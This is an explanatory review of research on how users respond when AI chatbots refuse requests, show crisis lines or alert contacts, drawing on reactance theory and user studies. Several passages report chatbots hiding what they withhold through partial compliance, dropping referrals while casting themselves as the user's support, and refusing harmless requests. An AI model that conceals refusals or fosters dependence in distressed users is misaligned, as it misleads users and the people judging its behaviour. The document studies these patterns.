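# How users respond when an AI visibly steps in to protect them

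## What changes when an AI steps in, and how users can respond

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly do what the user asks, but they sometimes depart from this to protect someone, by refusing a request, showing a crisis line number, passing the message to a different model, or alerting a relative or friend. A protective intervention is any such change in a system's behaviour meant to keep the user or someone else from harm. It is visible if the user can recognise it as an intervention, either because the system announces it or because the reply is plainly different from earlier ones. It is silent if the company makes the change without telling the user. Safety tests usually check whether a system intervened when it should have. Research on whether the intervention left the user better off is still new.

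In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues sent scripted messages to 17 chatbots for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026). In one conversation the simulated user wrote, "I actually think I might want to kill myself." Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 replied with crisis-line numbers for the United States and the United Kingdom and a website for finding help in other countries. The user declined and asked to keep talking. Claude then wrote, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere," and asked whether the user was safe, but it no longer mentioned outside help.

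That short exchange contains the whole chain. Something the user writes triggers a change in the system's behaviour, and a message appears. The message may include a referral, which points the user to outside help such as a crisis line. The user reacts, and the system responds to that reaction.

The trigger for an intervention can be much less obvious than a sentence about suicide. Anthropic scans conversations on Claude.ai with a classifier, a small AI model that flags fictional scenes about suicide as well as first-hand despair. Its detection systems also look for users who want advice on helping somebody else. Some of these people are in no danger, so for them the intervention is a false alarm. The trigger can also come from an earlier conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier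 warning signs that ChatGPT can draw on in a later chat. ChatGPT may therefore refuse a request that seems ordinary to the user because of something they wrote in a previous chat.

Chatbots differ widely in how they respond when a user declines a referral to outside help. All 2,550 conversations that Nepal and colleagues ran contained a referral, nearly always in the first reply. California has required companion chatbots to make such referrals since January 2026. The scripted user then declined up to ten times. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so through 0.01. Yet Opus 5.5 asked about the user's safety in every reply after a refusal, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in only 2% of them. Testers at Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that rates media for families, had reported in March that Claude "holds firm even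 when users push back". The two findings need not conflict, because the testers tried the consumer product, while Nepal and colleagues queried newer models directly, without the hidden instructions that apps may add, and counted only referrals as persistence.

### The forms an intervention takes

The plainest form of intervention is the hard refusal, an explicit statement that the system will not help with a request. For example, ChatGPT refuses requests for suicide or self-harm instructions and gives the user local crisis resources, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and found that 90% of the refusals were explicit. The refusals were seldom just a "no", and in 39% of them the model also offered something safer, such as general guidance or other resources.

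In a soft refusal, the AI steers away from the request without plainly declining it, so the reply looks ordinary but drifts off the point. ChatGPT's training allows for this, since OpenAI wants the model to redirect towards safer alternatives when signs of danger build up. One user interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had learned to spot the stock phrases inside paragraphs that seemed to carry on the conversation. She preferred hard refusals because she could at least tell when they were happening. Partial compliance is even harder to notice. The AI gives general information without disclosing that it has left out the part the user could act on.

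A crisis panel appears beside or above the chat. In Claude, it is a banner with links to helplines and to a short safety plan (a personal list of warning signs, ways to cope and people to contact). Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says a separate detection system triggers the banner. Users can dismiss it without affecting their account, and it then stays hidden for about two hours. Gemini has a "one-touch" version, which Google's *An update on our mental health work* describes as an immediate connection to a crisis hotline.

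Routing sends a message to a different model from the one the user was talking to. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes using it for parts of conversations that show acute distress. What the user sees depends on whether the company announces the switch.

Some systems can also end a conversation, so the user cannot continue that thread. Claude can do this in rare, extreme cases, but Anthropic introduced the ability as a precaution for the model's possible welfare, according to ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude's Well-Being*. Anthropic instructed Claude not to end a chat when the user shows signs of wanting to hurt themselves, according to *Claude AI will end 'persistently harmful or abusive user interactions'*. Usage reminders are a milder intervention. After a long session, ChatGPT may suggest a break, which the user can ignore.

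Some interventions alert a person outside the chat. Adults who use ChatGPT can nominate a trusted contact. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern about self-harm, the user first sees a notice that ChatGPT may notify that person, with suggestions for contacting them directly. Trained staff then review the conversation, which they aim to do in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a brief message that gives the general reason but no transcript. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* adds that conversations go to this review only after the user has received the notice, so the intervention is visible by design. The feature was still available in September 2026, when NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warned that setting it up could be hard for someone in crisis.

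### What people do next

Nepal and colleagues wrote their user's reactions in advance, but Tang and colleagues describe a real user, a man they call U2, who had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend. When it declined to continue with a subject, he felt angry and sad, "like I was losing a friend". Later he decided that "ChatGPT did the right thing by telling me to seek assistance". He attributed his change of mind partly to luck, since he lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre.

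So the same person can be angry at first and later accept the intervention. One source of the anger is what psychologists call reactance, the urge to push back when a freedom seems threatened. The acceptance can be grudging. Another interviewee, U3, came to think the machine was only trying to be safe but "still felt like nobody could help me".

Designers hope users will accept help straight away. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. Afterwards, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, a relative or another peer. None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had repeatedly recommended one. These figures describe what people did after a whole conversation, which may not have included an intervention, so they are at best a rough guide to how often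 referrals work.

Others stop replying. One respondent grew frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", gave up and went to sleep. Sixteen per cent of the sample went to sleep after their conversation, and Ajmani and colleagues read this as a sign that the immediate danger had eased. That may be right for many of them, but it seems a generous reading of the frustrated respondent's case. A company would have trouble telling from its logs why someone stopped typing, because users do so whether they have calmed down, given up or left for the hospital.

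Rephrasing is just as ambiguous, because the record shows a second attempt but not the reason for it. U5 remarked that alcohol tired him more as he aged, and the chatbot told him that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. A user in his position might reword the remark to clear up a misunderstanding, but another user might reword a dangerous request until the chatbot answers it.

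Concealment is even harder to detect. A clinician in the same study described clients who, after she had been obliged to report their suicidal intent, decided to tell her nothing more so that she would not call the police again. This evidence comes from therapy, but it probably applies to chatbots to some extent, because U5 said that after the chatbot's pushback he was no longer sure what would happen to the information he gave it.

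Finally, some people leave, as U6 did when she took her questions from ChatGPT to Gemini, which she found somewhat more useful. This is displacement, which means moving the same activity to another service or channel after an intervention. To the first company, it looks like the user ended the conversation.

### Why measures of success disagree

A researcher can study whether users liked the intervention, kept using the chatbot, took up the referral, or stayed safe. An intervention can do well on any one of these and badly on the rest.

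In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 42 of the 53 respondents were satisfied with their conversation, and none called a helpline. The conversation may have given them what they needed, or it may have been pleasant enough to put off a call that some of them should have made. The survey doesn't show which is true. It also recruited only people who already used chatbots in a crisis, through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, and it could not include anyone who had died in a crisis.

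Timing also matters. Tang and colleagues asked 32 users and 21 mental health professionals to rate refusals in written scenarios on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average rating was 3.49 for the effect within the first hours and 4.07 for the effect over days or longer, a pattern that U2's story fits. Professionals were a little more favourable than users, at 4.07 against 3.64. Both gaps are small next to the spread of the answers (standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.9 in the two groups), and the long-term figure is a forecast by people reading a scenario rather than a measured outcome.

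Continued use is a worse guide, because a chatbot can keep a user by dropping whatever the user objected to. Across the 17 chatbots in the September audit, those that stopped making referrals sooner more often presented themselves as the user's source of support (a rank correlation of −0.80). If users stay with such a chatbot, its retention figures will look good even though fewer people hear about help from other people.

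Observing whether people use a referral comes closer to measuring what matters than asking whether they would call. Nepal and colleagues, summarising earlier research, note that programmes to encourage help-seeking have improved attitudes without, on average, changing behaviour. Even an observed call is only a step towards safety, and someone who doesn't call may have rung a friend instead.

Safety itself is the hardest to measure, because the worst outcomes are rare and happen out of the company's sight. It can also move in the opposite direction from users' opinions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people see a crisis panel, 900 find it annoying, and one who would otherwise have attempted suicide calls for help. The panel has done its job despite a poor average rating. The usual measures don't capture this. OpenAI, for example, reported a 50% improvement in safe responses in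 long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm and, separately, no meaningful user preference for or against the safety summaries in everyday chats. These tests measured the model's replies and users' preferences, not how many people were harmed.

### How much weight each kind of evidence can bear

Randomised trials of behaviour come first. Researchers assign people by chance to see an intervention or not, or to see one of two versions, and record what they do. Random assignment matters because people who trigger a crisis panel are, as a group, in more trouble than people who don't, so a plain comparison of the two groups could make a useful panel look dangerous. Most of the relevant trials come from settings other than chatbots, such as online crisis referrals, content warnings and browser warning pages. They measure behaviour well, but they are limited as evidence of how people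 respond when something they regard as a friend steps in.

Rating experiments rank below them. Participants read different replies and score them, often after random assignment, so the comparison between wordings can be sound. But the scores are opinions, usually from people who are not the ones in distress. Li and colleagues cite two such experiments in which people judged curt refusals more harshly than informative ones. These results are useful for choosing a wording, but they don't show what a refused user does next.

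Interviews and open-ended surveys describe real encounters and can uncover reactions that nobody thought to test. They show that a reaction occurs and suggest why, but they can't establish how common it is. Tang and colleagues interviewed six users, all volunteers, so we can't estimate a rate of displacement from the one who moved to Gemini.

Complaints in the press and on forums rank lowest as evidence. They are useful for finding out how an intervention can go wrong, which is why Tang and colleagues drew their scenarios from news stories and Reddit threads. But the researchers warn that their collection was mostly negative because people seldom write about interactions that go well.

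Audits of chatbots, such as those by Nepal and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, fall outside this ranking. They can be large and carefully controlled, but they measure only the chatbot's behavior.

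## Why protective messages provoke resistance

The psychologist Jack Brehm published his theory of reactance in 1966 to explain why people sometimes do the opposite of what others urge them to do. The theory applies readily to protective interventions, since most of them tell people what to do or stop them from doing something. It also predicts that the same advice should meet less resistance if people still feel that the decision is theirs.

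### From a freedom to its restoration

*Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) describes reactance theory in four steps. First, a person has a freedom, which Brehm defines as anything they believe they can do, feel or think. It can be threatened only if they know about it and feel able to use it. Second, something threatens the freedom by making it harder to exercise. Third, the threat arouses reactance, an urge to get the freedom back, which is stronger when the freedom matters more. Fourth, the person tries to restore the freedom.

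Suppose someone has talked to a chatbot about their drinking every night for months, and one evening the chatbot declines to discuss it. They have lost something they thought they had, unlike a new user who never expected a chatbot to discuss drinking. If the theory is right, a rule that applies from the first day should cause less anger than the same rule introduced later.

Brehm also expected a stronger reaction when nothing else could meet the same need, although Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Tread on Me* that few researchers have tested this. The prediction poses a problem for anyone designing a crisis message, because users with nobody else to talk to may be the ones who most need help and most resent the interruption.

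People can restore a threatened freedom directly, by doing what the message warned against or refusing what it recommended. Researchers call this the boomerang effect. They can also restore it indirectly, such as by disparaging the source of the message, denying the danger or exercising a related freedom. After a crisis message, a user might refuse to call the helpline, insist that nothing is wrong, insult the chatbot or ask another chatbot the same question.

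If attempts to restore a threatened freedom fail, people may stop feeling reactance and give up, which Rosenberg and colleagues compare to learned helplessness. A user who stops arguing after the fifth referral may therefore have given up without being persuaded. But repeated threats can also have the opposite effect. Two of these researchers describe a "reactive spiral", in which anger left over from one threat makes a person more sensitive to the next. People tend to be most motivated to fight back when restoring the freedom looks moderately hard, and less so when it looks impossible. Since a chatbot user can open a rival app in seconds, the spiral seems more likely, but this is a guess from the theory.

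### How researchers measure it

Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly, so researchers inferred it from its supposed effects. This made it too easy to blame reactance whenever a campaign failed.

In 2005 the communication researchers Dillard and Shen ran two experiments on how people react to messages that threaten their freedom, one about flossing and one about student drinking. Participants read a message that made either a strong or a weak threat, rated from 0 to 4 how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated it had made them, and wrote down whatever had been on their minds as they read. Coders split these notes into single thoughts, removed statements of feeling and anything irrelevant, and counted the negative thoughts that remained.

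Dillard and Shen used the results to compare four accounts of reactance. Reactance might consist of anger alone, counter-arguments alone, both with separate effects on attitudes, or both so intertwined that their effects could not be told apart. The intertwined account fitted best for both topics, with anger and negative thoughts contributing about equally. According to Reynolds-Tylus, Rains's 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 participants supported the same account.

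The measure has a serious weakness, though. Kim, Levine and Allen (2017) found that personal insults and poor arguments produced the same blend of anger and negative thoughts as a threat to freedom. Careful studies therefore first ask whether participants felt their freedom was threatened, using statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me". In *Pushing Reactance Theory*, a 2025 experiment with 955 participants, the theory's sequence of steps explained the data better than rival accounts did, but the participants were people who had been asked for advice, not people receiving it.

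### How much the wording matters

Forceful language makes people modestly angrier. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (Li and Shi, 2025) pooled 33 studies and found that strongly threatening language had a correlation of 0.21 with anger, 0.17 with negative thoughts and 0.20 with reactance overall. At a correlation of 0.20, if one of two equal groups read a forceful message and the other a mild one, about 58% of the first group would show above-average reactance, compared with 42% of the second. Whether a message stressed the benefits of acting or the drawbacks of not acting made no significant difference.

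Hong Kong Baptist University's *Ditch the directives* also reports that reactance was higher for text than for video, and when the message concerned a repeated behaviour. Both results bear on chatbots, because chatbot conversations are mostly text and are a habit for many users.

Forceful messages typically use "must", "have to", exclamation marks and statements that the reader has no choice, while milder ones use words such as "could" and "consider". *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 health studies with 10,658 participants and found results broadly in line with the theory, though they varied widely between studies. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the number of forceful features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted. So a designer can't rely on deleting a few imperatives to prevent resistance.

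Whether the anger changes what people do is much less certain. Li and Shi found a correlation of −0.23 between anger and persuasion. Multiplying this by the 0.21 correlation between forceful language and anger gives about −0.05, a crude estimate that suggests forceful messages lose very little persuasion by making people angry. *Reactance to anti-binge drinking messages* (Shorey-Fennell and Magnan, 2019) followed 244 young adults and found that forceful messages raised anger and, through it, affected how much people intended to drink. A week later, however, the messages had made no difference to how much they had drunk. An older experiment did find a boomerang effect, with college students drinking more after a high-threat message. In a different field, Rode and colleagues (2022) pooled 20 experiments on telling people that scientists agree about climate change and found little evidence that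 such messages backfire.

Averages can hide people who react strongly. In *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level*, Beutler, Edwards and Someah (2018) pooled 13 controlled studies of therapy with 1,208 patients. Highly reactant patients did better with less directive therapists, a large effect of 0.79 standard deviations. A therapist can get to know a patient's temperament over several sessions, but a crisis banner usually shows everyone the same words.

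### Reminding people that they are free

The easiest remedy is to remind people that they can say no. In the "but you are free" technique, someone asks for something, such as bus fare, and adds "but you are free to accept or refuse". Carpenter's 2013 review covered 42 studies and over 22,000 people. According to *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know*, the technique doubled the chances that people would agree, but it worked less well when the request was not made face to face.

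Later work suggests that this result overstates the effect. Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of the "But-you-are-free" technique*, analysed 52 experiments with 19,528 participants and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations. But only seven studies had a low risk of bias, and in those the effect was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.40. That range includes both no effect and one nearly as large as the overall average. The technique may also work differently when a chatbot suggests calling a crisis line than when a person asks a stranger face to face for some change.

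Health campaigns use a similar closing line, such as "The choice is yours". Rosenberg and colleagues cite experiments in which the line made a message less threatening. They also cite others in which it had no effect or backfired, because the line was too short or the message was already gentle. Offering more than one way to comply may work better. In one experiment on preventing skin cancer, messages that suggested sunscreen or protective clothing aroused less reactance than messages that gave only one option.

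### One crisis message, written two ways

Consider an invented message to an American user who has mentioned suicide. The number 988 reaches the national crisis line. Here is a commanding version:

> You must call 988 immediately. You have no other safe choice. I will not continue this conversation until you have spoken to a professional.

And here is one that preserves choice:

> I'm worried about your safety. You could call or text 988 now, or ask someone you trust to come and stay with you. You can choose which to try first, and we can keep talking while you decide.

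The commanding version threatens the user's freedom to decide whom to talk to and takes away their freedom to continue the chat. The theory predicts anger and counter-arguments ("it doesn't know me", "helplines never work"), followed by an attempt to regain control. The most direct way to do that is not to call. The user might also falsely say they have called, because this reopens the conversation.

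In the second version, the user can follow the advice and still feel that they made the decision. The theory predicts less anger and fewer counter-arguments, but probably still some of both, because any attempt to persuade threatens freedom to some extent. It doesn't predict that the user will call, since a message can avoid causing resentment and still have no effect.

The last sentence of the gentler version limits the choice to the two sources of help because a suicidal person could take the stock line, "the choice is yours", to include suicide. Closing lines sometimes backfire when the message is already gentle, so this would be the first sentence to try removing in a test. The two versions above differ in both tone and the threat to stop talking, so any test should also separate those effects. That would take four versions, with the chat either left open or closed for each tone.

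Tone may matter less in a crisis than in an ordinary health campaign. Rosenberg and Siegel found in 2021 that controlling messages aroused the most reactance in people who felt safe and certain beforehand. Among people who felt uncertain, a controlling message aroused no more reactance than a supportive one. Many people in crisis presumably feel uncertain, and a short command has the advantage of being clear.

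### Experiments with chatbots

The closest test of these predictions is *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), which asked 158 Americans to imagine they were about to ignore good advice, for example by eating fast food despite high blood pressure. Participants told a chatbot their plan, and it tried to change their minds. For one group, the chatbot was direct ("You should not buy a new larger television"). For another, it politely made suggestions and asked whether they had considered an alternative. For a third, it pretended to let its disapproval slip and then corrected itself.

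The direct chatbot made people angrier than the polite one (2.45 against 1.73 on a seven-point scale) and seemed more threatening to their freedom (2.75 against 2.00). These differences are fairly large (0.70 and 0.77 standard deviations), but even the direct chatbot's scores were well below the midpoint, so the typical reaction was mild. The pretended slips caused about as much anger as the direct style.

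Participants also described how the reply had affected their plans. In the direct group, 52% of answers showed no change, compared with 27% in the polite group. An intention to follow the advice appeared in 11% of the direct group's answers and 33% of the polite group's. One participant said that the direct chatbot "Made me want to watch TV just to spite the algorithm", but admitted that it was right. Some people found the polite message bland, and one expected to forget it.

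The experiment supports the theory's prediction about wording, but only for intentions in imagined, low-stakes situations. The direct messages were also terse, which some participants complained about, so brevity may explain part of the difference. In a thesis on advice from conversational agents, Hashemi Novin found that directness alone did not affect whether people followed the advice, but that advice matching the user's existing preferences lowered reactance. Protective interventions rarely have that advantage, because they usually come when the user wants something else.

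People may also react to how much an AI system does on its own initiative. Oh, Nah and Yang surveyed 297 people for *How Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Technology and User Agency Influence AI Perceptions*. Those who saw their AI applications as more autonomous reported more threat to their freedom and more reactance, but they also found the applications more personalised, which offset the negative effect. A survey like this can't establish causation.

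### Shame, rejection and frustration

Users can be upset by a protective message without feeling reactance, the urge to resist a threat to their freedom, and the difference affects what they do next. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (2015) lists two other motives for resisting a message: reluctance to change and concern about deception. A user who suspects that a crisis number is there mainly to protect the company from lawsuits will not be reassured by hearing that they are free to ignore it.

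Guilt often makes people more compliant. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effect of Guilt on Compliance* (2016) combined 47 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.26 between guilt and compliance, whereas reactance would make people less compliant. One participant who talked to the chatbot with the pretended slips told Cox and colleagues, "Even though it is a robot I don't want to disappoint it". But guilt can also turn into reactance. *New Directions in Reactance Research* describes an experiment in which guilt directly increased anger, and led to negative thoughts once people realised the message was trying to make them feel guilty.

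Shame is more dangerous because it concerns the whole person rather than one act, and people who feel it tend to hide. Another participant felt shamed by the same chatbot's comment on a meal and said they would probably not eat at all. The chatbot had recommended a healthier meal, so this reaction wasn't defiance. A user who feels ashamed after a crisis message may apologise, say they are fine and never raise the subject again.

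Feeling rejected is different from losing a choice. U2 felt that he was losing a friend when ChatGPT declined to go on, and he was grieving as well as angry. Someone in that position probably wants the relationship back more than the choice, so they might plead, test whether the chatbot still cares, or withdraw. Telling them that the decision is theirs could make things worse if it sounds like a goodbye. An offer to keep talking addresses the loss more directly.

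Users feel simple frustration when they can't complete their task. A participant who had wanted help with a purchase complained to Cox and colleagues, "I did not need a lesson on spending". A frustrated user will rephrase the question or look elsewhere, and will be content with an answer. A reactant user may keep arguing even after finding the answer, because they object to the chatbot deciding for them.

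Anger ratings alone can't distinguish these reactions, and the standard questions about reactance cover only some of them. Cox and colleagues asked about guilt and shame but combined the two into one score. Their rating scales had no question about rejection, although several people in the direct group wrote that they felt ignored or disregarded.

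## How the wording and frequency of refusals change the reaction

Users react worse to some kinds of chatbot refusal than to others, even when the request is the same. Wester and colleagues tested this in *"As an AI language model, I cannot"* (2024), an early experiment with about 105 participants. According to *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the main result was that people found brief denials without a reason more frustrating than informative ones, and also less useful, appropriate and relevant. Larger experiments have since compared more kinds of refusal. In one of them, the refusal people liked best was one they could hardly recognise as a refusal.

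### Five replies to the same question

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) borrowed three ways of refusing from Wester's experiment and added a fourth. In the study, 480 Americans each put two ready-made questions to each of four mock chatbots, giving 3,840 ratings in all. The questions sounded harmless, but each came with a motive, and every participant played both well-meaning and malicious users. One question asked for classic jokes, and the motive was either to compile a light-hearted coffee-table book or to find jokes that might offend certain groups.

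GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, in five forms. A direct refusal gave no elaboration ("I can't answer that"). An explained refusal added the reason. A redirection combined an open refusal with related, safer information. Partial compliance gave general information without mentioning what it left out. Full compliance answered the question.

Participants rated every reply on seven-point scales. The table shows how much the average scores for each kind of refusal differed from those for a full answer.

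| Reply | Seemed to comply | Satisfaction | Seemed transparent | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance | −1.34 | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |
| Redirection | −3.13 | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Explained refusal | −3.39 | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Direct refusal | −4.18 | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |

Satisfaction averaged 5.52 for full answers, about 4.1 for partial compliance, which is close to the middle of the scale, and about 2.1 for direct refusals. Partial compliance lowered satisfaction and raised frustration about 60% less than direct refusals did. Explaining a refusal made it seem much more transparent but improved satisfaction by only 0.77 points.

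The first column of the table suggests that participants liked replies roughly in proportion to how much they resembled an answer. Partial compliance resembled one closely, which may be why it did so well. The researchers had told GPT-4o not to say it was refusing part of the request, so participants had little sign that anything was missing.

The choice of questions also helped partial compliance score well. Participants asked, for example, how vaccines work or what the benefits of a balanced diet are, and general information covers most of what people want to know about such topics. Partial compliance would probably have scored worse if it had left out the main thing the user wanted to know, such as the safe dose of a medicine.

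Participants still preferred full answers when playing someone malicious, and rated them the most ethically appropriate. The kind of reply explained about 22% of the variation in those ethical ratings, and the user's motive explained 0.04%. This is weak evidence that people don't care what chatbots help with, because the answers contained nothing that could hurt anyone and the researchers couldn't check whether participants stayed in role.

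Zheng and colleagues also conclude that participants with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals than those with harmless ones, but adding up their published coefficients gives the opposite result. Compared with a full answer to a harmless request, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by about 3.9 points when the motive was harmless and 3.3 points when it was malicious. Partial compliance lowered it by about 1.6 points in both cases. The confusion arose because half the participants got refusals only for their malicious requests and the other half only for their harmless ones, so the regression could not separate the effect of motive from the effect of an unjustified refusal. The corrected pattern is also easier to believe, since someone with an innocent question has better grounds for complaint.

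A more serious limitation for partial compliance is that every exchange ended after one reply. In a real conversation, a user who got a vague answer would probably ask for the missing detail. The chatbot would then have to refuse openly or be vague again, and the experiment didn't test how people would react to either.

### When refusals become frequent

An explanation seems to help less when refusals are common. Nahar and colleagues showed 599 Americans 18 questions each on subjects such as health, law and finance, along with an AI system's replies. Half the answers were false, containing plausible errors that the researchers had generated with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One group got an answer to every question. For the other groups, the system refused two or four questions ("I'm unable to answer that question"), with or without a reason. The reason was that it had found too little relevant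 information or that the information conflicted.

Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were rare, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 when they were frequent. The second increase was small enough to be chance.

Without an explanation, rare and frequent refusals scored almost the same. Both scores were near the bottom of the scale, and frequent refusals could hardly have scored lower, so the experiment is a poor test of whether irritation builds up. It is better evidence that a stock explanation becomes less effective with repetition. Participants who met four refusals read each of the two reasons twice, while those who met two read each reason once. The repetition may have made the reasons sound automatic, in which case an explanation written for each question might stay effective for longer.

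Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even when the refusals were explained. Definite answers, true or false, scored about 1.9 points higher for satisfaction than refusals, while true answers scored only about 0.75 points higher than false ones. Participants had some idea that the false answers were wrong, since they rated them about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones.

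Although participants disliked individual refusals, all five groups rated the system as a whole about equally at the end. The exception was participants with a strong preference for definite answers, who rated the systems that refused 0.41 points lower. Participants did not think a system's other answers were more accurate if it sometimes refused.

These refusals expressed a lack of knowledge and were not meant to protect anyone, so they are limited as evidence about protective refusals. A chatbot that says "I found conflicting information" implies nothing about the user, but to explain a protective refusal it usually has to suggest that the request is dangerous or wrong, which may itself cause offence. In the two experiments, explanations raised satisfaction by 17% of the scale's range for the rare refusals that Nahar and colleagues tested, and by 13% for those of Zheng and colleagues, who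 gave reasons such as the risk of enabling harm. This hints at such a difference, but the studies differ in too many other ways to establish it.

The preference for false answers probably applies better here, as a warning about measurement. If people would rather have a doubtful answer than none when little is at stake, a company can't use their satisfaction to judge whether a refusal was right.

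### Votes and chat logs

Participants in these experiments reacted to requests that other people had written. Pasch (2025) instead used about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type their own requests, see replies from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. According to Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, refusing on ethical grounds cut a reply's chance of winning from 36% to 8%. Refusals are at a particular disadvantage in this test because the voter can often see another chatbot's answer beside them. Pasch also didn't adjust for differences between the requests that chatbots refused and those they answered, and those differences may account for part of the gap.

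Kireyev used two large public collections of chat logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, to compare how often users sent another message after a chatbot refused a request and after it answered one. Chatbot replies are partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. This makes the comparison close to an experiment. The data allowed precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of these, a refusal reduced the share of users who wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, it had no clear effect.

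Simply comparing refusals with answers would exaggerate how much refusals drive users away, because people who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever the chatbot replies. With one model, Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. After Kireyev adjusted for what users had asked, the gap was 3 points and no longer clearly different from zero.

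In the logs, terse refusals by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 reduced continuation by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6. This agrees with the rating experiments, but it comes from a single model, and Kireyev presents it only as a first check. The audience may matter as much as wording. Refusals by GPT-4o reduced continuation by 7.6 points among general users and by 2.9 in a sample weighted towards risky messages.

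These figures may not generalize, because the models are mostly old and the two collections attract enthusiasts and testers. Sending another message also isn't necessarily a good sign. In one user group, 78% of the messages after a refusal repeated the request or pushed it further. If fewer users continue after a refusal, that is bad for a company worried about losing customers. When the refusal was meant to protect the user, it could be a success or a failure, depending on where the user went.

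### Shame and betrayal

A refusal can hurt more when someone has come to a chatbot for emotional support. Tang and colleagues interviewed 16 people about refusals in such conversations. In their earlier survey, the average ratings of refusals were all close to 4, which meant neither helpful nor harmful.

The survey supports little more than the conclusion that reactions were roughly neutral, with wide disagreement. If each person counts once, the gap of 0.43 between users and professionals has a standard error of about 0.5, so it could easily be chance. Only 13 of the 32 users had been refused while seeking support, so most were judging an experience they had never had. The scenarios were also likely to make refusals look bad, because the researchers found them by searching for words such as "deny", "reject" and "stopped working".

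The interviews give more detail about what hurts users when a chatbot refuses. U1, who uses chatbots to save her energy because of a disability, began with administrative tasks and moved on to very personal conversations after a parent died. "The first time the guardrails hit you, this feels awful," she recalled. She felt shame when the chatbot said that it couldn't discuss something or that she had brought up something inappropriate. One of the professionals feared that someone who already felt hopeless would conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

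Expectations made the hurt worse. U2, who felt he was losing a friend, had read newspaper articles about ChatGPT and heard acquaintances describe wonderful conversations with it, which gave him the idea that it might be a friend. When it refused him, he thought, "how dare you? You're my friend". U3 regarded the chatbot as a tool but still felt "kind of betrayed" when it wouldn't help in an online quarrel.

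Several interviewees wanted refusals that didn't blame them. U1 liked the wording used by the companion app Replika: "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." This is gentle, but it would mislead users if the company had decided that the app should avoid the topic. U6 suggested having the chatbot say that it makes mistakes and doesn't want them to hurt the user. This explanation is true, and it also attributes the refusal to the chatbot's limits.

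Li and colleagues examined how 16 chatbots refuse harmful requests and found that 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, while only about 7% cited the system's rules or its inability to help. Even for requests about suicide and self-harm, around 40% of refusals presented the request as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but those released by early 2026 did so in at most 4%. An apology may sound hollow from a machine, but it doesn't tell distressed people that they have done something wrong. Li and colleagues studied only the models' words, so we don't know whether users miss the apologies.

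Users and professionals also suggested changes to what a chatbot does before and after it refuses. U1 imagined a "listening mode" in which the chatbot would stop responding in its usual way but the user could keep writing. Professionals suggested acknowledging the user's feelings before declining. Both groups wanted chatbots to explain their limits before a conversation becomes personal. One professional said she similarly tells all her patients that she must act if she becomes very concerned that they will kill themselves. Reactance theory supports giving this notice early, but so far the idea is based on the opinions of a few interviewees.

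### The refusal that users can't see

Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a general approach to refusals, partly because they think it acknowledges users' autonomy. U1's experience suggests a problem with this. She accepted that soft refusals "can feel gentler for people newer to LLMs", but she preferred hard refusals because she could recognise them. With experience, she came to see soft refusals as camouflage that made it harder to work out what was going on and spoiled the voice she relied on for support.

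The two findings are compatible if people like a concealed refusal until they learn to spot it. An experiment with one reply per conversation captures only their reaction before they learn. But U1 is one person, and she was describing replies that changed the subject. Partial compliance stays on the subject, so users may take longer to notice it, if they notice it at all.

The transparency ratings show how well partial compliance concealed what was left out. Participants rated partial compliance and explained refusals almost equally for openness about what the chatbot had chosen to disclose, with averages of about 4.4 and 4.3. The scores should have been far apart, because the explained refusals included a reason for withholding information, while the partial answers hid that anything was withheld. People can't judge how open a reply is about an omission they haven't noticed, so a company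 that relied on such ratings could conclude that its least open refusals were among its most transparent.

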